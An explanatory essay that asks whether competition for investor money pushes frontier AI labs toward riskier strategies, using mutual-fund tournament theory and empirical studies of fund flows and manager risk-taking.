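# Does investment in the leading AI labs push them towards riskier strategies?

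## What is the worry, and what does "riskier" mean?

Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. Training is so expensive that some of them, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have raised very large sums from outside investors, who can choose among several rivals. Some people who study AI safety worry that competition for this money pushes the labs to take risks they would otherwise avoid.

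The argument has a close relative in finance. Savers tend to move their money into the investment funds that did best last year, and a manager's fees grow with the size of the fund. If a rise to the top of the rankings brings in far more money than an equal fall drives away, the manager can gain from a gamble that is no better on average than playing safe. Put AI labs in the place of funds and the argument has four links:

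1. Benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI models, let outsiders see which lab has the best model.
2. Capital and talented staff flow to that lab out of proportion to its lead.
3. The labs anticipate this.
4. They therefore choose riskier strategies than they would if rewards rose in step with performance.

Writers on AI safety usually give a shorter version of the worry. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, points to the labs' multi-billion-dollar valuations and growing pay packages, and argues that fierce competition may distort the costs and benefits of developing AI responsibly. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) likens AI development to a "winner-take-all" contest, and says that public companies under quarterly pressure to show investors progress have little room for safety work that takes months or years. Both go directly from competition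 to neglected safety, whereas the finance argument is about gambling.

### Where the money comes from and where it goes

Training a model means adjusting billions of numbers inside it, over and over, until its outputs improve. This takes weeks or months on huge numbers of specialised chips. The lab needs more of this computing capacity, known in the industry as "compute", for experiments and every time a customer uses the finished model. It pays most of the cost of a new model before that model brings in any revenue.

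Anthropic's prospectus, the document a company publishes before it first sells shares to the public, gives an idea of the scale. The revenue and percentages below come from the summary in Huxiu's *Anthropic递交338页S-1招股书 拟纳斯达克上市冲刺美国AI第一股* (2026), and the last column is calculated by multiplying them.

| Period | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure cost as a share of revenue | Implied cost |
|---|---|---|---|
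| 2023 | $41 million | 1,056% | about $430 million |
| 2025 | $4.6 billion | 160% | about $7.3 billion |
| First half of 2026 | $16.3 billion | 48% | about $7.8 billion |

In 2023 Anthropic's revenue would have covered less than a tenth of its compute costs. Investors paid for the rest, and without them the company would not have built its next model. It has since become less dependent on them, and made its first quarterly operating profit in the second quarter of 2026. But it has also committed to spending several times the roughly $131 billion it holds in cash. Huxiu puts its compute commitments for the next eight to ten years at over $530 billion, while Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts them at roughly $800 billion.

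One way labs raise capital is through a private funding round, in which a company sells new shares to chosen investors at a negotiated price. Anthropic (2026) announced in May that it had raised $65 billion in this way at a "post-money" valuation of $965 billion. A valuation is the total worth of a company implied by the price investors pay for its shares, and "post-money" means that the total includes the new cash. The new investors' $65 billion therefore bought a little under 7% of the company. At half the valuation, it would have bought about 13%. Labs care about their valuations because a higher one means the existing owners give up less of the company to fund each new data centre. Anthropic's chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, said the money would help the company "stay at the research frontier".

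The labs have also begun to sell shares to the general public. SpaceX, which owns the lab xAI, did so in June 2026, and Parekh (2026), in *AI*, expects OpenAI to follow in 2027. Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October for a listing on Nasdaq. Private investors set a new price at most every few months, but public investors set one every trading day, so a disappointing model can lower a listed lab's valuation within hours.

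Some cloud companies, which rent out data centres, also supply computing power to the labs they invest in. Of Anthropic's $65 billion, $15 billion came from large cloud companies, including $5 billion from Amazon, and the same announcement mentioned an agreement for up to five gigawatts of computing capacity from Amazon. OpenAI's 2025 accounts, made public through the press, show the same pattern. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* puts OpenAI's revenue at $13.07 billion and its costs at $34 billion, with close to half of those costs going to Microsoft, which also owns part of OpenAI. A cloud company may therefore finance a lab partly to secure a large customer, which has little to do with which lab tops a ranking this month.

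These costs keep the field small. In *Why AI Labs Are Starting to Look Like Sports Teams*, the venture firm Sequoia Capital described how "daunting costs" had left five "finalists": Microsoft with OpenAI, Amazon with Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Sequoia is an investor in Anthropic, so it has reasons to favour this description. Still, with so few competitors, each can watch the others closely.

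### How outsiders tell who is ahead

The simplest kind of benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, such as mathematics problems with known answers, which testers give to every model to compare their scores. A voting leaderboard instead ranks models by people's preferences. On Arena, the most prominent one, users see two anonymous answers side by side and vote for the better. According to The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026), users have cast more than 10 million votes, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google routinely cite their Arena rank when they launch a model. Arena also sells evaluations, and its customers include model labs. A composite index merges many tests into one number. The research group Epoch AI builds its Epoch Capabilities Index from 41 benchmarks and gives higher scores to models that do well on the harder ones. Epoch combines them partly because single benchmarks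 tend to "saturate" within one to three years, meaning that the best models score too high for the test to separate them. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes a similar index made from nine evaluations and says that it may not suit every use.

The tests mostly agree on which models are best. Across 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean that two benchmarks put the models in exactly the same order and 0 that their orders were unrelated. That is probably enough to tell the leading group from the rest, but it is much less useful for telling which of two close rivals is first. The argument depends on investors thinking that they know which one is.

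### Gambling and harming

In the literature on funds, risk means how widely results may vary around their average. Someone who moves a year's savings from a bank account into one company's shares takes more risk in this sense, because they may end the year much richer or much poorer. Neither outcome would noticeably affect their neighbours.

In debates on AI safety, "risk" usually means the expected harm to people outside the firm. For example, a dry cleaner who dumps used solvent into the ground behind the shop saves the same amount every month. The shop's profits are as steady as before, but people who drink from nearby wells are worse off.

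An AI lab's results can also become less predictable without putting outsiders in more danger, and the reverse can happen too. Suppose a lab can train its next model by a familiar method that will score 150 on some index, or by an untried one that is equally likely to score 140 or 160. The untried method has the same average score but a wider spread. If the lab would test either model equally carefully, outsiders are in roughly the same danger whichever method it chooses. They may even be safer if the gamble fails, because a weaker model can usually do less damage. Now suppose the lab keeps to the familiar method but cuts its safety testing from two months to two weeks to be sure of releasing on schedule. Its income for the year becomes more predictable, but the chance that a dangerous flaw reaches the public goes up.

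Shareholders can lose no more than they put in, and an AI disaster could do much more damage than that. Harm to others would therefore only partly show up as a wider spread of outcomes for the owners, even if the disaster ruined the lab as well. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes the company's warning that a catastrophic AI incident might be more than any single insurer, and "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", could cover. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. Almost all of a loss like that would fall on people who own no shares in the lab, and a share price cannot reflect it.

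Research on AI races uses both senses, sometimes under the same word. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) treats the danger as an externality, economists' term for a cost that falls on others and that the decision-maker therefore ignores. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, studied a risk that fell only on the player who took it. They paired up participants, who chose each round between "Safe" development, which moved them one step along a track, and "Unsafe" development, which moved them one and a half steps and earned them more immediately. Each Unsafe choice raised the player's own chance of a setback if they won or tied, up to a ceiling of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. So although the option was called "Unsafe", the experiment measured how willing people are to gamble with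 their own prize.

Neither of Fernández Domingos and Han's preregistered predictions came true. Players facing a 60% ceiling chose Unsafe about as often as players facing 90%, and their general taste for risk did not predict what they chose. After these tests failed, the researchers explored the data and found that players who had fallen behind chose Unsafe more and players who were ahead chose it less. That pattern resembles what we might expect from funds and labs in a contest, but it is an exploratory finding with thin statistical support. The estimated effect of being ahead just passes the usual significance threshold in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and misses it in another (p = 0.113).

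### What labs might do, and where the argument could break

If the argument is right, we would expect labs to make larger bets. Some would be technical, such as using most of a year's compute on one untested idea. Others would be financial, such as signing contracts for data centres that they could pay for only if they grew rapidly for several more years. These bets mainly widen the spread of outcomes.

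A lab might also manipulate the rankings. *Leaderboard Incentives* (Chen, Zhang and Hardt, 2026) models this as a game in which a benchmark's designer first decides how to test, and developers then decide how much of their post-training (the tuning that follows a model's main training) to aim at the leaderboard. This practice, known in slang as "benchmaxxing", doesn't fit either sense of risk very well. The lab spends effort on looking better, perhaps without making its model much more useful, and the direct victims are the investors and customers who believed the score. People in AI safety worry most that labs will do less safety work, by running shorter tests before release, assigning fewer researchers to the problem, or making weaker promises about when to stop. That could harm others even if the lab isn't gambling.

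Each of the four links in the argument can fail while the others hold. The first fails if two labs are nearly level, or if different tests favour different models, because the benchmarks then do not identify a leader. A lab that responds to the rewards by inflating its scores weakens this link further by making the leader harder to identify.

Investors may know which lab leads and still not rush to invest in it. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* called a winner-take-all market unlikely because most large institutions will in effect buy a piece of every big AI company, though "momentum matters at the margins". In Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky*, the question for investors is whether a lab can stand out through its products, business relationships and trust, "Not simply a better model." By contrast, the newsletter benn describes how excitement passed from OpenAI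 to Google to Anthropic as each released the model of the moment, and how Anthropic then overtook OpenAI in revenue and valuation. But this is one sequence of events, and Anthropic was also improving its products over the same period.

Even if investors do move their money to whichever lab is ahead, this affects a lab's strategy only if the people who run the lab expect it and act on it. Compute contracts that run for eight or ten years might make a single release matter less to them than it does to commentators. On the other hand, Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as saying that the company will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement (AI that builds better AI). Companies write prospectuses partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so they tend to list every danger they can think of, but this one still suggests that Anthropic's managers plan with their rivals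 in mind.

Expecting a reward also doesn't always lead a lab to take risks. A lab that is already ahead may prefer locking in, which means cutting risk to protect its lead. Felstead acknowledges that labs may have a profit motive to build safe AI if customers demand it or if the labs fear costly regulation. And a lab can behave dangerously for reasons unrelated to investors. If its founders rushed a release because they badly wanted to be first, the lab would look much the same from outside as one trying to impress the market, but changing how investors behave would do little to slow it down.

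## Why would a fund manager gamble to top the rankings?

A mutual fund pools the savings of many people, and its manager usually earns a fixed percentage of its assets. Hallahan and Faff point out in *Tournament Behavior in Australian Superannuation Funds* that ordinary savers choose funds mostly by past returns. A good year therefore raises the manager's pay in two ways, because the existing investments grow and new money arrives.

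Whether this tempts a manager to gamble depends on the flow-performance relation, which is how much money enters or leaves the fund at each level of return. If every extra point of return brings in the same amount of money, and every lost point drives that same amount away, the manager gains nothing on average from a gamble that doesn't raise the average return.

### Pay that works like an option

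Jans and Otten (2005), in *Tournaments in the UK Mutual Fund Industry*, compare a fund manager's position to "a free call option", since a very good year brings in a lot of money and a very bad one drives little away. A call option is the right, but not the duty, to buy a share at a fixed price on a set date. If the fixed price is $10 and the share ends at $17, the holder buys it for $10 and gains $7. If the share ends at $5, the holder doesn't buy it and loses only what the option cost. Option holders therefore like share prices to swing widely, because they gain more from a bigger rise but lose no more from a bigger fall.

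In an invented example, a fund receives new money worth 5% of its assets for each point of return above 10%, and loses no investors if it returns less. The manager can earn a sure 8%, or bet on a coin toss that returns 17% on heads and loses 5% on tails. The bet returns 6% on average, so it is worse for the savers. But the sure 8% attracts no new money, while the bet has an even chance of attracting an inflow of 35%, which makes its expected inflow 17.5%.

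For a fund that starts with $100 million, the possible results are:

| Choice | Return | Assets before new money | New money | Final assets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Play safe | 8% | $108 million | none | $108 million |
| Bet, heads | 17% | $117 million | $35 million | $152 million |
| Bet, tails | -5% | $95 million | none | $95 million |

On average, the bet leaves the fund with $123.5 million. A manager who earns 1% of the final assets would then make an average of $1.235 million instead of $1.08 million, about 14% more. But the savers who were already in the fund end up, on average, $2 million poorer together than if the manager had played safe.

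Now suppose savers also withdrew 5% of the fund's assets for each percentage point its return fell below 10%. The safe choice would lose the fund 10% of its assets. The bet would either bring in 35% or drive away 75%, an average loss of 20%, so this manager would take the safe 8%.

The difference is that the inflow in the original example is a convex function of the return: it is flat up to 10% and then slopes upwards. If we draw a straight line between any two points on the graph of a convex function, no part of the line falls below the graph. Jensen's inequality is a consequence of this. Writing f(R) for the inflow at return R, and E for the average over all possible outcomes, it states:

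E[f(R)] ≥ f(E[R])

In the example, the left side is 17.5%, and the right side is the inflow at a sure 6%, which is zero.

The same inequality shows that widening the spread of returns without changing their average can't reduce the expected inflow. Suppose a manager adds to an uncertain return R a gamble G that averages zero whatever R turns out to be. By Jensen's inequality, the average of f(R + G) for each value of R is at least f(R). Averaging over all values of R gives E[f(R + G)] ≥ E[f(R)].

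Extra spread raises the expected inflow only if it can carry the fund past the threshold. A coin toss between returns of 2% and 10% averages 6% and attracts no new money. With the same average, a toss between 17% and -5% has an expected inflow of 17.5%, and one between 26% and -14% has an expected inflow of 40%. A manager with this pay who is indifferent to risk would look for the largest bet available.

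### Racing for first place

A fixed threshold of 10% is unrealistic, because savers compare funds with each other. If most funds earn 20% one year, a fund that earns 12% will look poor. The return a manager needs depends on what rivals do, and they face the same problem. Economists call a contest a tournament when rewards depend on rank and those at the top earn far more than the rest.

Chen, Hughson and Stoughton (2024), in *Strategic Mutual Fund Tournaments*, worked out who should gamble in such a contest, and when. In their model, two or more equally skilled managers compete over two periods, such as the two halves of a year. In each period, a manager picks a level of risk between zero and some maximum. The manager's return is then drawn at random from a bell curve centred on zero, with the chosen risk as its standard deviation, so about two-thirds of possible returns lie within that distance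 of zero. Taking more risk carries no penalty and doesn't change the average return. After the first period, the managers see everyone's returns and choose again. The manager with the highest total return at the end wins the whole prize, so each manager wants the best chance of finishing first.

Suppose there are only two managers, the leader is one point ahead at half-time, and the most risk either can take in the second half is a standard deviation of one point. If the leader takes no risk, the other manager needs a gain of more than one point, which happens 16% of the time. If the leader gambles as well, the gap between them depends on two random draws instead of one. Its standard deviation rises from 1 to about 1.41, and the trailing manager overtakes 24% of the time. So the leader should lock in by cutting risk to zero, however small the lead, and the trailing manager should take as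 much risk as possible. In the first half, neither manager's choice of risk matters, because each has an even chance of being ahead at half-time anyway.

A third manager changes this. Suppose the leader has two rivals who are level with each other and both take the maximum risk of one. If the leader locks in a lead of a, the chance of winning is Φ(a)², where Φ(a) is the chance that one rival's draw is below a. If the leader gambles, the chance of winning is the average of Φ(x)² over the leader's possible final scores x. The table gives both chances, with the two-manager contest for comparison.

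| Lead | One rival: lock in | One rival: gamble | Two rivals: lock in | Two rivals: gamble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 25% | 33% |
| 0.25 | 60% | 57% | 36% | 41% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 64% | 48% | 48% |
| 1 | 84% | 76% | 71% | 63% |
| 2 | 98% | 92% | 96% | 87% |

In the top row, the manager is level with two rivals who are gambling. A manager who plays safe wins only if both rivals have a below-average period, which has a one in four chance (a half times a half). Gambling too raises the chance of winning to one in three, because all three managers are then equally likely to win. With a lead of one, playing safe is clearly better, and the two choices break even at a lead of about 0.52.

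A leader with two rivals has to beat whichever of them does better, so a small lead isn't worth protecting. The better of two such draws averages 0.56, so a manager who stops at 0.25 will usually lose to at least one rival. Chen and colleagues base their rule on the distribution of this better score. A leader below the distribution's mode (the most likely score, here about 0.51) should always gamble, and one above its median (the value the better score exceeds half the time, here about 0.54) should always lock in. Between the two, the choice depends on how much risk the leader can take.

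The more rivals a manager has, the larger a lead must be before it is worth locking in. Against four level rivals, a manager with no lead wins 6% of the time by playing safe and 20% by gambling, and locking in becomes worthwhile only at a lead of almost one. In a different model by Roche and Sahuguet, where cautious managers earn a fee based on how far they beat their peers, a larger industry also led to more risk-taking.

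A shorter final period has the opposite effect, because rivals have less time to get lucky. The standard deviation of a fund's return grows with the square root of time, so if it is 1 over six months, it is about 0.41 over one month. The lead at which a manager facing two rivals should lock in then falls from 0.52 to about 0.21, so a lead that is too small to protect in July may be worth protecting in December.

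With three or more managers, everyone should take the maximum risk in the first half of the year. One reason, shown in the top row of the table, is that from a level start the manager who plays safe has the worst chance of winning. The other is that whoever is ahead at half-time gains the option of locking in the lead. Against two rivals who are level with each other, that option adds nothing to the leader's chance of winning at a lead of 0.25 and about nine percentage points at a lead of two. At a lead of three it adds only about three points, because a manager that far ahead would nearly always win anyway. Chen and colleagues argue this step less formally than the others, treating the option as if it had the same value for any leader, although its value varies with the lead.

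The usual account comes from Brown, Harlow and Starks, who introduced the idea of a mutual fund tournament in 1996. They expected managers who were behind at mid-year to raise their risk to catch up. In the model of Chen and colleagues, trailing managers are already taking all the risk they can, and only leaders with a big enough lead change their risk, by lowering it. Both accounts predict that leaders will take less risk than trailing managers late in the year. To tell them apart, we need to know which managers changed their risk and whether the size of the lead mattered.

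### Why some leaders might gamble

*Risk-taking behavior in mutual fund tournaments* (Taylor, 2003) came to nearly the opposite conclusion about leaders. As Hallahan and Faff explain the argument, a manager's best strategy depends on what they are trying to beat. If the target is a fixed benchmark such as a share index, a manager who is ahead can buy the index and keep the lead, while one who is behind has to gamble. If the target is another manager, the leader expects the other to gamble and so gambles too. The trailing manager, expecting this, may then do better by playing safe.

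If the trailing manager plays safe, the leader will want to do so as well, which gives the trailing manager a reason to switch. In another invented example, the leader is three points ahead of one rival, and each must choose between cash, which returns nothing, and the same basket of shares. The shares have a 60% chance of rising by ten points and a 40% chance of falling by ten. If both managers make the same choice, the leader stays ahead. If only the trailing manager buys shares, the leader is overtaken if they rise. If only the leader buys them, the leader is overtaken if they fall. The leader therefore wants to match the rival, while the rival wants to be different, so both need to be unpredictable. In equilibrium, when neither can gain by changing strategy, the leader buys shares 60% of the time and the trailing manager 40%. The leader buys them more often because holding cash risks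 losing the lead if shares rise, which is more likely than a fall.

According to *Difference in Interim Performance and Risk Taking with Short-Sale Constraints* (Basak and Makarov, 2010), Taylor found that each manager tries to "confuse" the other, so the leader chooses the riskier strategy only with some probability.

Taylor's result conflicts less with that of Chen and colleagues than it seems to. In Taylor's model, the leader makes their own fund's return less predictable to keep the gap between the two funds from changing. Copying a rival's bet is another way to protect a lead. Managers can't do this in Chen and colleagues' main model, because each manager's gamble is independent of the others. When Chen and colleagues also let managers bet on the whole market, they found that a trailing manager gains nothing from that bet, since the leader could make it too. Trailing managers do better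 with gambles that nobody else has taken.

Basak and Makarov also found that leaders take more risk, but for a reason unrelated to copying. They modelled a very large number of small funds whose inflows rise faster the further they pull ahead of the industry average. Each manager can hold a risky share or a safe bond, and can't bet on the share's price falling. The pattern of inflows makes managers want results as far from the average as possible, in either direction. Leaders can do this best with the share, because they have more money to bet. If the share moves by 10%, a fund that has grown to $120 million gains or loses $12 million, while one that has shrunk to $90 million gains or loses only $9 million. The leaders therefore buy the share, and the trailing managers hold the bond to set their results apart from the average.

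No fund in this model plays safe to lock in a lead, because the reward keeps growing with the margin of victory. The case for locking in a lead therefore depends on the prize going to whoever finishes first, however small the margin. If a fund that wins by ten points attracts far more money than one that wins by a single point, leaders have a reason to keep gambling.

Basak and Makarov's result also depends on managers' attitude to risk. It holds for managers who are fairly tolerant of risk. Those who strongly dislike risk care little about winning the tournament and invest in much the same way whether they are ahead or behind.

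### Gambling instead of working

These managers choose only how much to gamble. In *Tournament Rewards and Risk Taking* (Hvide, 2002), contestants also choose how hard to work. Employers sometimes set up tournaments, for example by promoting only the best salesperson, hoping everyone will try harder. In Hvide's model, the contestants take too much risk and put in little effort.

The two problems are connected, because effort improves a manager's chance of winning less when luck matters more. Suppose a manager has one equally matched rival and could raise their own expected score by 0.1 through extra research. If both managers' results have a standard deviation of 1, the research raises the chance of winning from 50% to 52.8%. If the standard deviation is 5, the chance rises only to 50.6%. A manager who finds the research tiring may decide it isn't worth doing.

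This makes the tournament more harmful than in Chen and colleagues' model, where gambling changes who wins but not the average return. When managers also work less, the average return falls, and savers are worse off even if they spread their money across every fund. Hvide found that an employer could restore high effort and low risk by giving the highest prize to the person with the "most moderate" result, which removes the benefit of an extreme outcome. It would be strange, though, for savers to choose funds this way.

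*Less Risk, More Effort* (Jacober and Santos-Pinto, 2025) shows that in tournaments where players choose both effort and risk, people who overestimate their own ability may take less risk than realistic ones, and may then work harder. Because they believe they are better than their rivals, they think they already have something like a lead, and they would rather lock it in than endanger it with a gamble.

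### What the results depend on

The assumption that risk is free is fairly realistic for funds. Chen and colleagues note that any manager can add risk cheaply with futures, which are contracts to buy or sell something later at a price agreed now. The result also holds if gambling has a moderate cost. Suppose three managers are level, two of them are gambling, and every gamble lowers the gambler's average return. The third still does better by gambling too, as long as the drop in average return is less than about 0.2 standard deviations of the gamble. For gambles with a standard deviation of ten points, that limit is nearly two points of return, and savers would bear the loss.

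Changing strategy may also have a cost, such as the fees for selling some investments and buying others. Chen and colleagues mention earlier work by Goriaev, Palomino and Prat in which such costs make the size of the lead matter even with two funds.

The assumption that managers are equally able is harder to defend. If everyone knew it was true, savers would have no reason to send their money to the winner, who would just be the luckiest. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this objection and answer that managers differ in skill by an unknown amount, so a high return is evidence of skill and savers can reasonably follow it. But if savers are looking for evidence of skill, the case for locking in is weaker, because a leader who stops taking risks in June produces no more of it. Savers might suspect that the first half was luck, and might even prefer a runner-up whose record covers the whole year.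 Chen and colleagues conclude that the leader would wait longer before locking in.

The contest also needs an end date. Funds have one because newspapers and rating firms publish rankings of calendar-year returns, but AI labs have no such date. A leader with two rivals should protect a lead of one if one period is left. If four periods were left, and the leader had to choose one level of risk for all of them, the rivals' results would have a standard deviation of two. The lead would then be only half a standard deviation, just below the break-even point, so the leader should gamble.

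The last assumption is that finishing last is no worse than finishing second. In practice, a fund company may dismiss a manager who does very badly, so a manager with little hope of winning might play safe to avoid coming last. Chen and colleagues suggest that such fears could explain why, in their data, funds far behind reduced their risk as well.

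## Did fund managers behave as the theory predicts?

Economists have tested separately whether savers favour the top funds so heavily and whether managers change how much risk they take in response. They have disputed both claims, but the evidence about savers is firmer.

### How savers respond to returns

*Costly Search and Mutual Fund Flows* (Sirri and Tufano, 1998) followed 690 American share funds from 1971 to 1990. It measured a fund's flow as the growth in its assets over a year, minus the growth from its own return. If a fund starts with $100 million, earns 10% and ends with $125 million, its flow is 15%. The paper ranked each fund against others with the same objective, such as long-term growth, and compared its rank with its flow in the following year.

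The table gives the extra flow that was associated with a rise of five percentiles, for example from the 85th to the 90th. The estimates control for the fund's size, fees and volatility, and for the growth of its category.

| Where the fund ranked | Extra flow, as a share of its assets |
|---|---|
| Bottom fifth | none |
| Second-lowest fifth | 0.5% |
| Middle fifth | 1.4% |
| Second-highest fifth | 0.3% |
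| Top fifth | 8.4% |

The differences among the lower four groups could easily be due to chance, but the top fifth clearly differs from the rest. Even so, rank and the other factors together explain only about 14% of the variation in flows.

Savers paid most attention to the latest results. Among top funds, last year's rank had roughly three times the effect of the rank from either of the two years before. Savers also followed crude rankings. To measure each fund's record more carefully, Sirri and Tufano adjusted five years of returns for how closely the fund moved with the market. Among funds with the same adjusted record, those at the top of the simple one-year ranking still attracted extra money.

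This shape makes a manager's position resemble a call option, but Sirri and Tufano warned that the option "may not be entirely free", because savers may dislike volatile funds. When the standard deviation of a fund's monthly returns rose from the average of 5% to 6%, its flow fell by about one percentage point. This drop is small compared with the reward for reaching the top, and the estimate isn't statistically significant (p = 0.105).

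The database left out most funds that had closed. A fund that loses nearly all its investors is likely to close, so these omissions could have made the line look flat at the bottom. For 1987 to 1990, however, Sirri and Tufano also had data on 58 closed funds, and the pattern stayed the same when they counted each closure as an outflow of 100%.

Spiegel and Zhang (2013), in *Mutual fund risk and market share-adjusted fund flows*, raised a more serious problem. Most studies pool all funds, which can produce a curve that doesn't describe any single fund. In an invented example, small funds grow by 20% when their return is average, and by two points more or less for each point their return is above or below average. Large funds don't grow when their return is average, and they gain or lose only half a point for each point of return. Both relations are straight lines, but the small funds' returns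 are ten points above or below average, while the large funds' are only two points above or below.

| Fund | Return compared with average | Flow |
|---|---|---|
| Small, bad year | -10 points | 0% |
| Large, bad year | -2 points | -1% |
| Large, good year | +2 points | +1% |
| Small, good year | +10 points | +40% |

Plotting all four on one graph gives a nearly flat line that rises steeply at the end. Yet no manager in the example gains new money on average from a gamble, because each one's own line is straight. Spiegel and Zhang showed that savers do respond more strongly to some real funds than to others. They reproduced the usual convex result, but found that it largely disappears under a different specification and that several other predictions of a convex relation fail. *Mutual Fund Flows and Performance* (Ma, 2013), a survey of the field, describes "a large amount of conflicting results".

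Newer data still show a bonus for the top funds. Chen and colleagues tested their tournament model on funds from 1999 to 2022 and found markedly larger inflows above the 80th percentile. They also cite research showing that funds with five stars from the rating firm Morningstar attract substantially more money than funds with four. But the bonus may have shrunk. According to *Changes in Mutual Fund Flows and Managerial Incentives* (2010), flows became less sensitive to high performance after 2000. Top funds also attracted less money when funds in general did well, and when funds' returns were close together. The latter makes sense, because savers then gain little by choosing a top fund over the others.

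### Did trailing managers gamble?

*Of Tournaments and Temptations* (Brown, Harlow and Starks, 1996) studied 334 growth funds and found that those behind at mid-year raised their volatility more than those ahead. Brown and Starks later explained their reasoning in *Compensation Structures in the Mutual Fund Industry*, published in strategy+business. A typical manager might receive a bonus of 100% of salary for finishing in the top quarter of comparable funds, 50% for the next quarter, and nothing below the median, so a manager who is below the median in autumn has no bonus to lose.

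The study treated each year from 1980 to 1991 as a separate tournament. It split the funds by whether their return up to July was above or below the median, then compared each fund's volatility before and after that point. The effect was much stronger in the later years, when the press paid more attention to rankings.

Busse (2001), in *Another Look at Mutual Fund Tournaments*, repeated the test with daily instead of monthly returns, and the effect disappeared. Daily returns give a more precise measure of risk. With monthly returns, a fund's volatility after July is estimated from only five numbers, and the estimate is typically off by about a third. With daily returns, the typical error is about 7%.

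Busse traced the difference to autocorrelation, meaning that a fund's return on one day is related to its return on the day before. Suppose a fund gains or loses 1% every day. If the days are independent, its returns over two days have a standard deviation of about 1.4%. If the second day always repeats the first, the standard deviation is 2%, even though each day is no riskier. Risk measured from monthly returns can therefore rise even if the manager did nothing to raise it.

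Chevalier and Ellison (1995), in *Risk Taking by Mutual Funds as a Response to Incentives*, avoided part of this problem by comparing the shares that funds owned in September and December. They first estimated how flows depended on returns, then used this to work out whether a fund with a given return so far would gain from more or less risk. Funds did tend to change the risk of their portfolios in the direction that would increase their expected flows.

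Other studies disagree about when trailing managers took extra risk. *Compensation Incentives and Risk Taking Behavior*, a Federal Reserve paper on the years from 1976 to 1993, reports that they did so only in the early part of that period, whereas Brown and colleagues had found the effect growing stronger over much the same years. *Changes in Mutual Fund Flows and Managerial Incentives* reports that before 2000 trailing managers took more risk towards the end of the year, but that they did not do so afterwards. We would expect more agreement if managers were responding to a stable incentive.

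### Did leaders play safe?

Chen and colleagues compared leaders and trailing funds with the funds in between to find out which group had changed its risk. They used daily returns and counted a fund as a leader if it was above the 80th percentile for its style at the end of June.

The leaders then cut their annualised volatility by 0.421 percentage points relative to the middle group, as the model predicts. But the trailing funds also cut theirs, by 0.337 points, which the model doesn't predict. The difference between leaders and trailing funds, which earlier researchers had set out to explain, was less than a tenth of a point. Even the leaders' cut is small, given that the average fund in Sirri and Tufano's sample had a volatility of about 17% a year (5% a month).

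The size of the lead mattered much more. A fund that was ten points ahead of the 80th percentile at the end of June cut its volatility by 6.31%. This drop could also be regression to the mean, since a fund usually needs a risky portfolio to get ten points ahead, and unusually high volatility tends to fall by itself. But leading funds also made larger cuts when Chen and colleagues measured their position in November instead of July. Their model predicts this, and regression to the mean explains it less easily.

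Qiu (2003), in *Termination Risk, Multiple Managers and Mutual Fund Tournaments*, found something similar in data from 1992 to 1999. Managers at the very top tended to lock in their positions, and those close behind them had more incentive to raise their risk. Managers doing badly seemed to limit their risk because they might lose their jobs.

### Fear of dismissal

Kempf, Ruenzi and Thiele (2008), in *Employment Risk, Compensation Incentives and Managerial Risk Taking*, reasoned that the stock market determines whether managers care more about the reward for a top ranking or about keeping their jobs. When share prices rise, savers put a lot of money into funds, so reaching the top pays well, and a manager who is dismissed can find other work. When prices fall, even the best funds attract little money, and fund companies close weak funds and dismiss more managers. Trailing managers should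 therefore take more risk in good years and less in bad ones.

The study tested this on 18,924 yearly observations of American funds from 1980 to 2003. It estimated the risk a manager intended to take from the shares the fund held in the second half of the year and the volatility of those shares in the first half. A fund therefore doesn't appear to take more risk just because its shares have become more volatile. The table, calculated from the study's figures, shows how many funds changed their risk by more than the median fund of the same type did that year. Higher numbers mean that more funds moved towards risk.

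| Market in the first half of the year | Leading funds | Trailing funds |
|---|---|---|
| Rising (17 years) | 45% | 55% |
| Falling (7 years) | 58% | 41% |
| All 24 years | 49% | 50% |

Managers responded to their rank in opposite ways in good and bad years, so the effect doesn't show in the bottom row. The contrast is especially clear between 1991 and 2002. In 1991, when the market had risen by 16% at mid-year, 66% of trailing funds made an above-median change, compared with 34% of leading funds. In 2002, when the market had fallen by 12% at mid-year, 33% of trailing funds and 67% of leading funds did so. This could explain why earlier studies disagreed, since each covered a different mix of good and bad years.

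The fear of dismissal had the larger effect. In falling markets, the top-ranked funds increased their intended risk by more than the bottom-ranked ones, and the difference was 10.5% of the average fund's risk. In rising markets, the bottom-ranked funds increased theirs by more, but the difference was only about 6%.

The same pattern could appear if funds simply tended to return to an ordinary level of risk. The funds that fall behind in a rising market are often the ones with the safest shares, while in a falling market they are often the ones with the riskiest. Trailing funds would then add risk after a rise and reduce it after a fall, even if their managers never thought about bonuses or dismissal. However, Kempf and colleagues also ran regressions that controlled for each fund's risk in the first half of the year, and the pattern remained nearly as strong.

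Kempf and colleagues' result is harder to reconcile with *Changes in Mutual Fund Flows and Managerial Incentives*, which found that low performers shifted towards risk less when average performance was high. Kempf and colleagues' explanation is that winners can attract more money in a good year, while the other paper's is that savers care less in such years about which funds won. So it remains unclear whether a boom makes managers take more risk.

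The threat of dismissal can also encourage gambling. Suppose a company dismisses any manager who finishes the year more than five points behind the average fund. A manager who is three points behind in June can keep the job by copying the average portfolio until December. A manager who is eight points behind would certainly lose it by doing the same, and so has a strong incentive to gamble.

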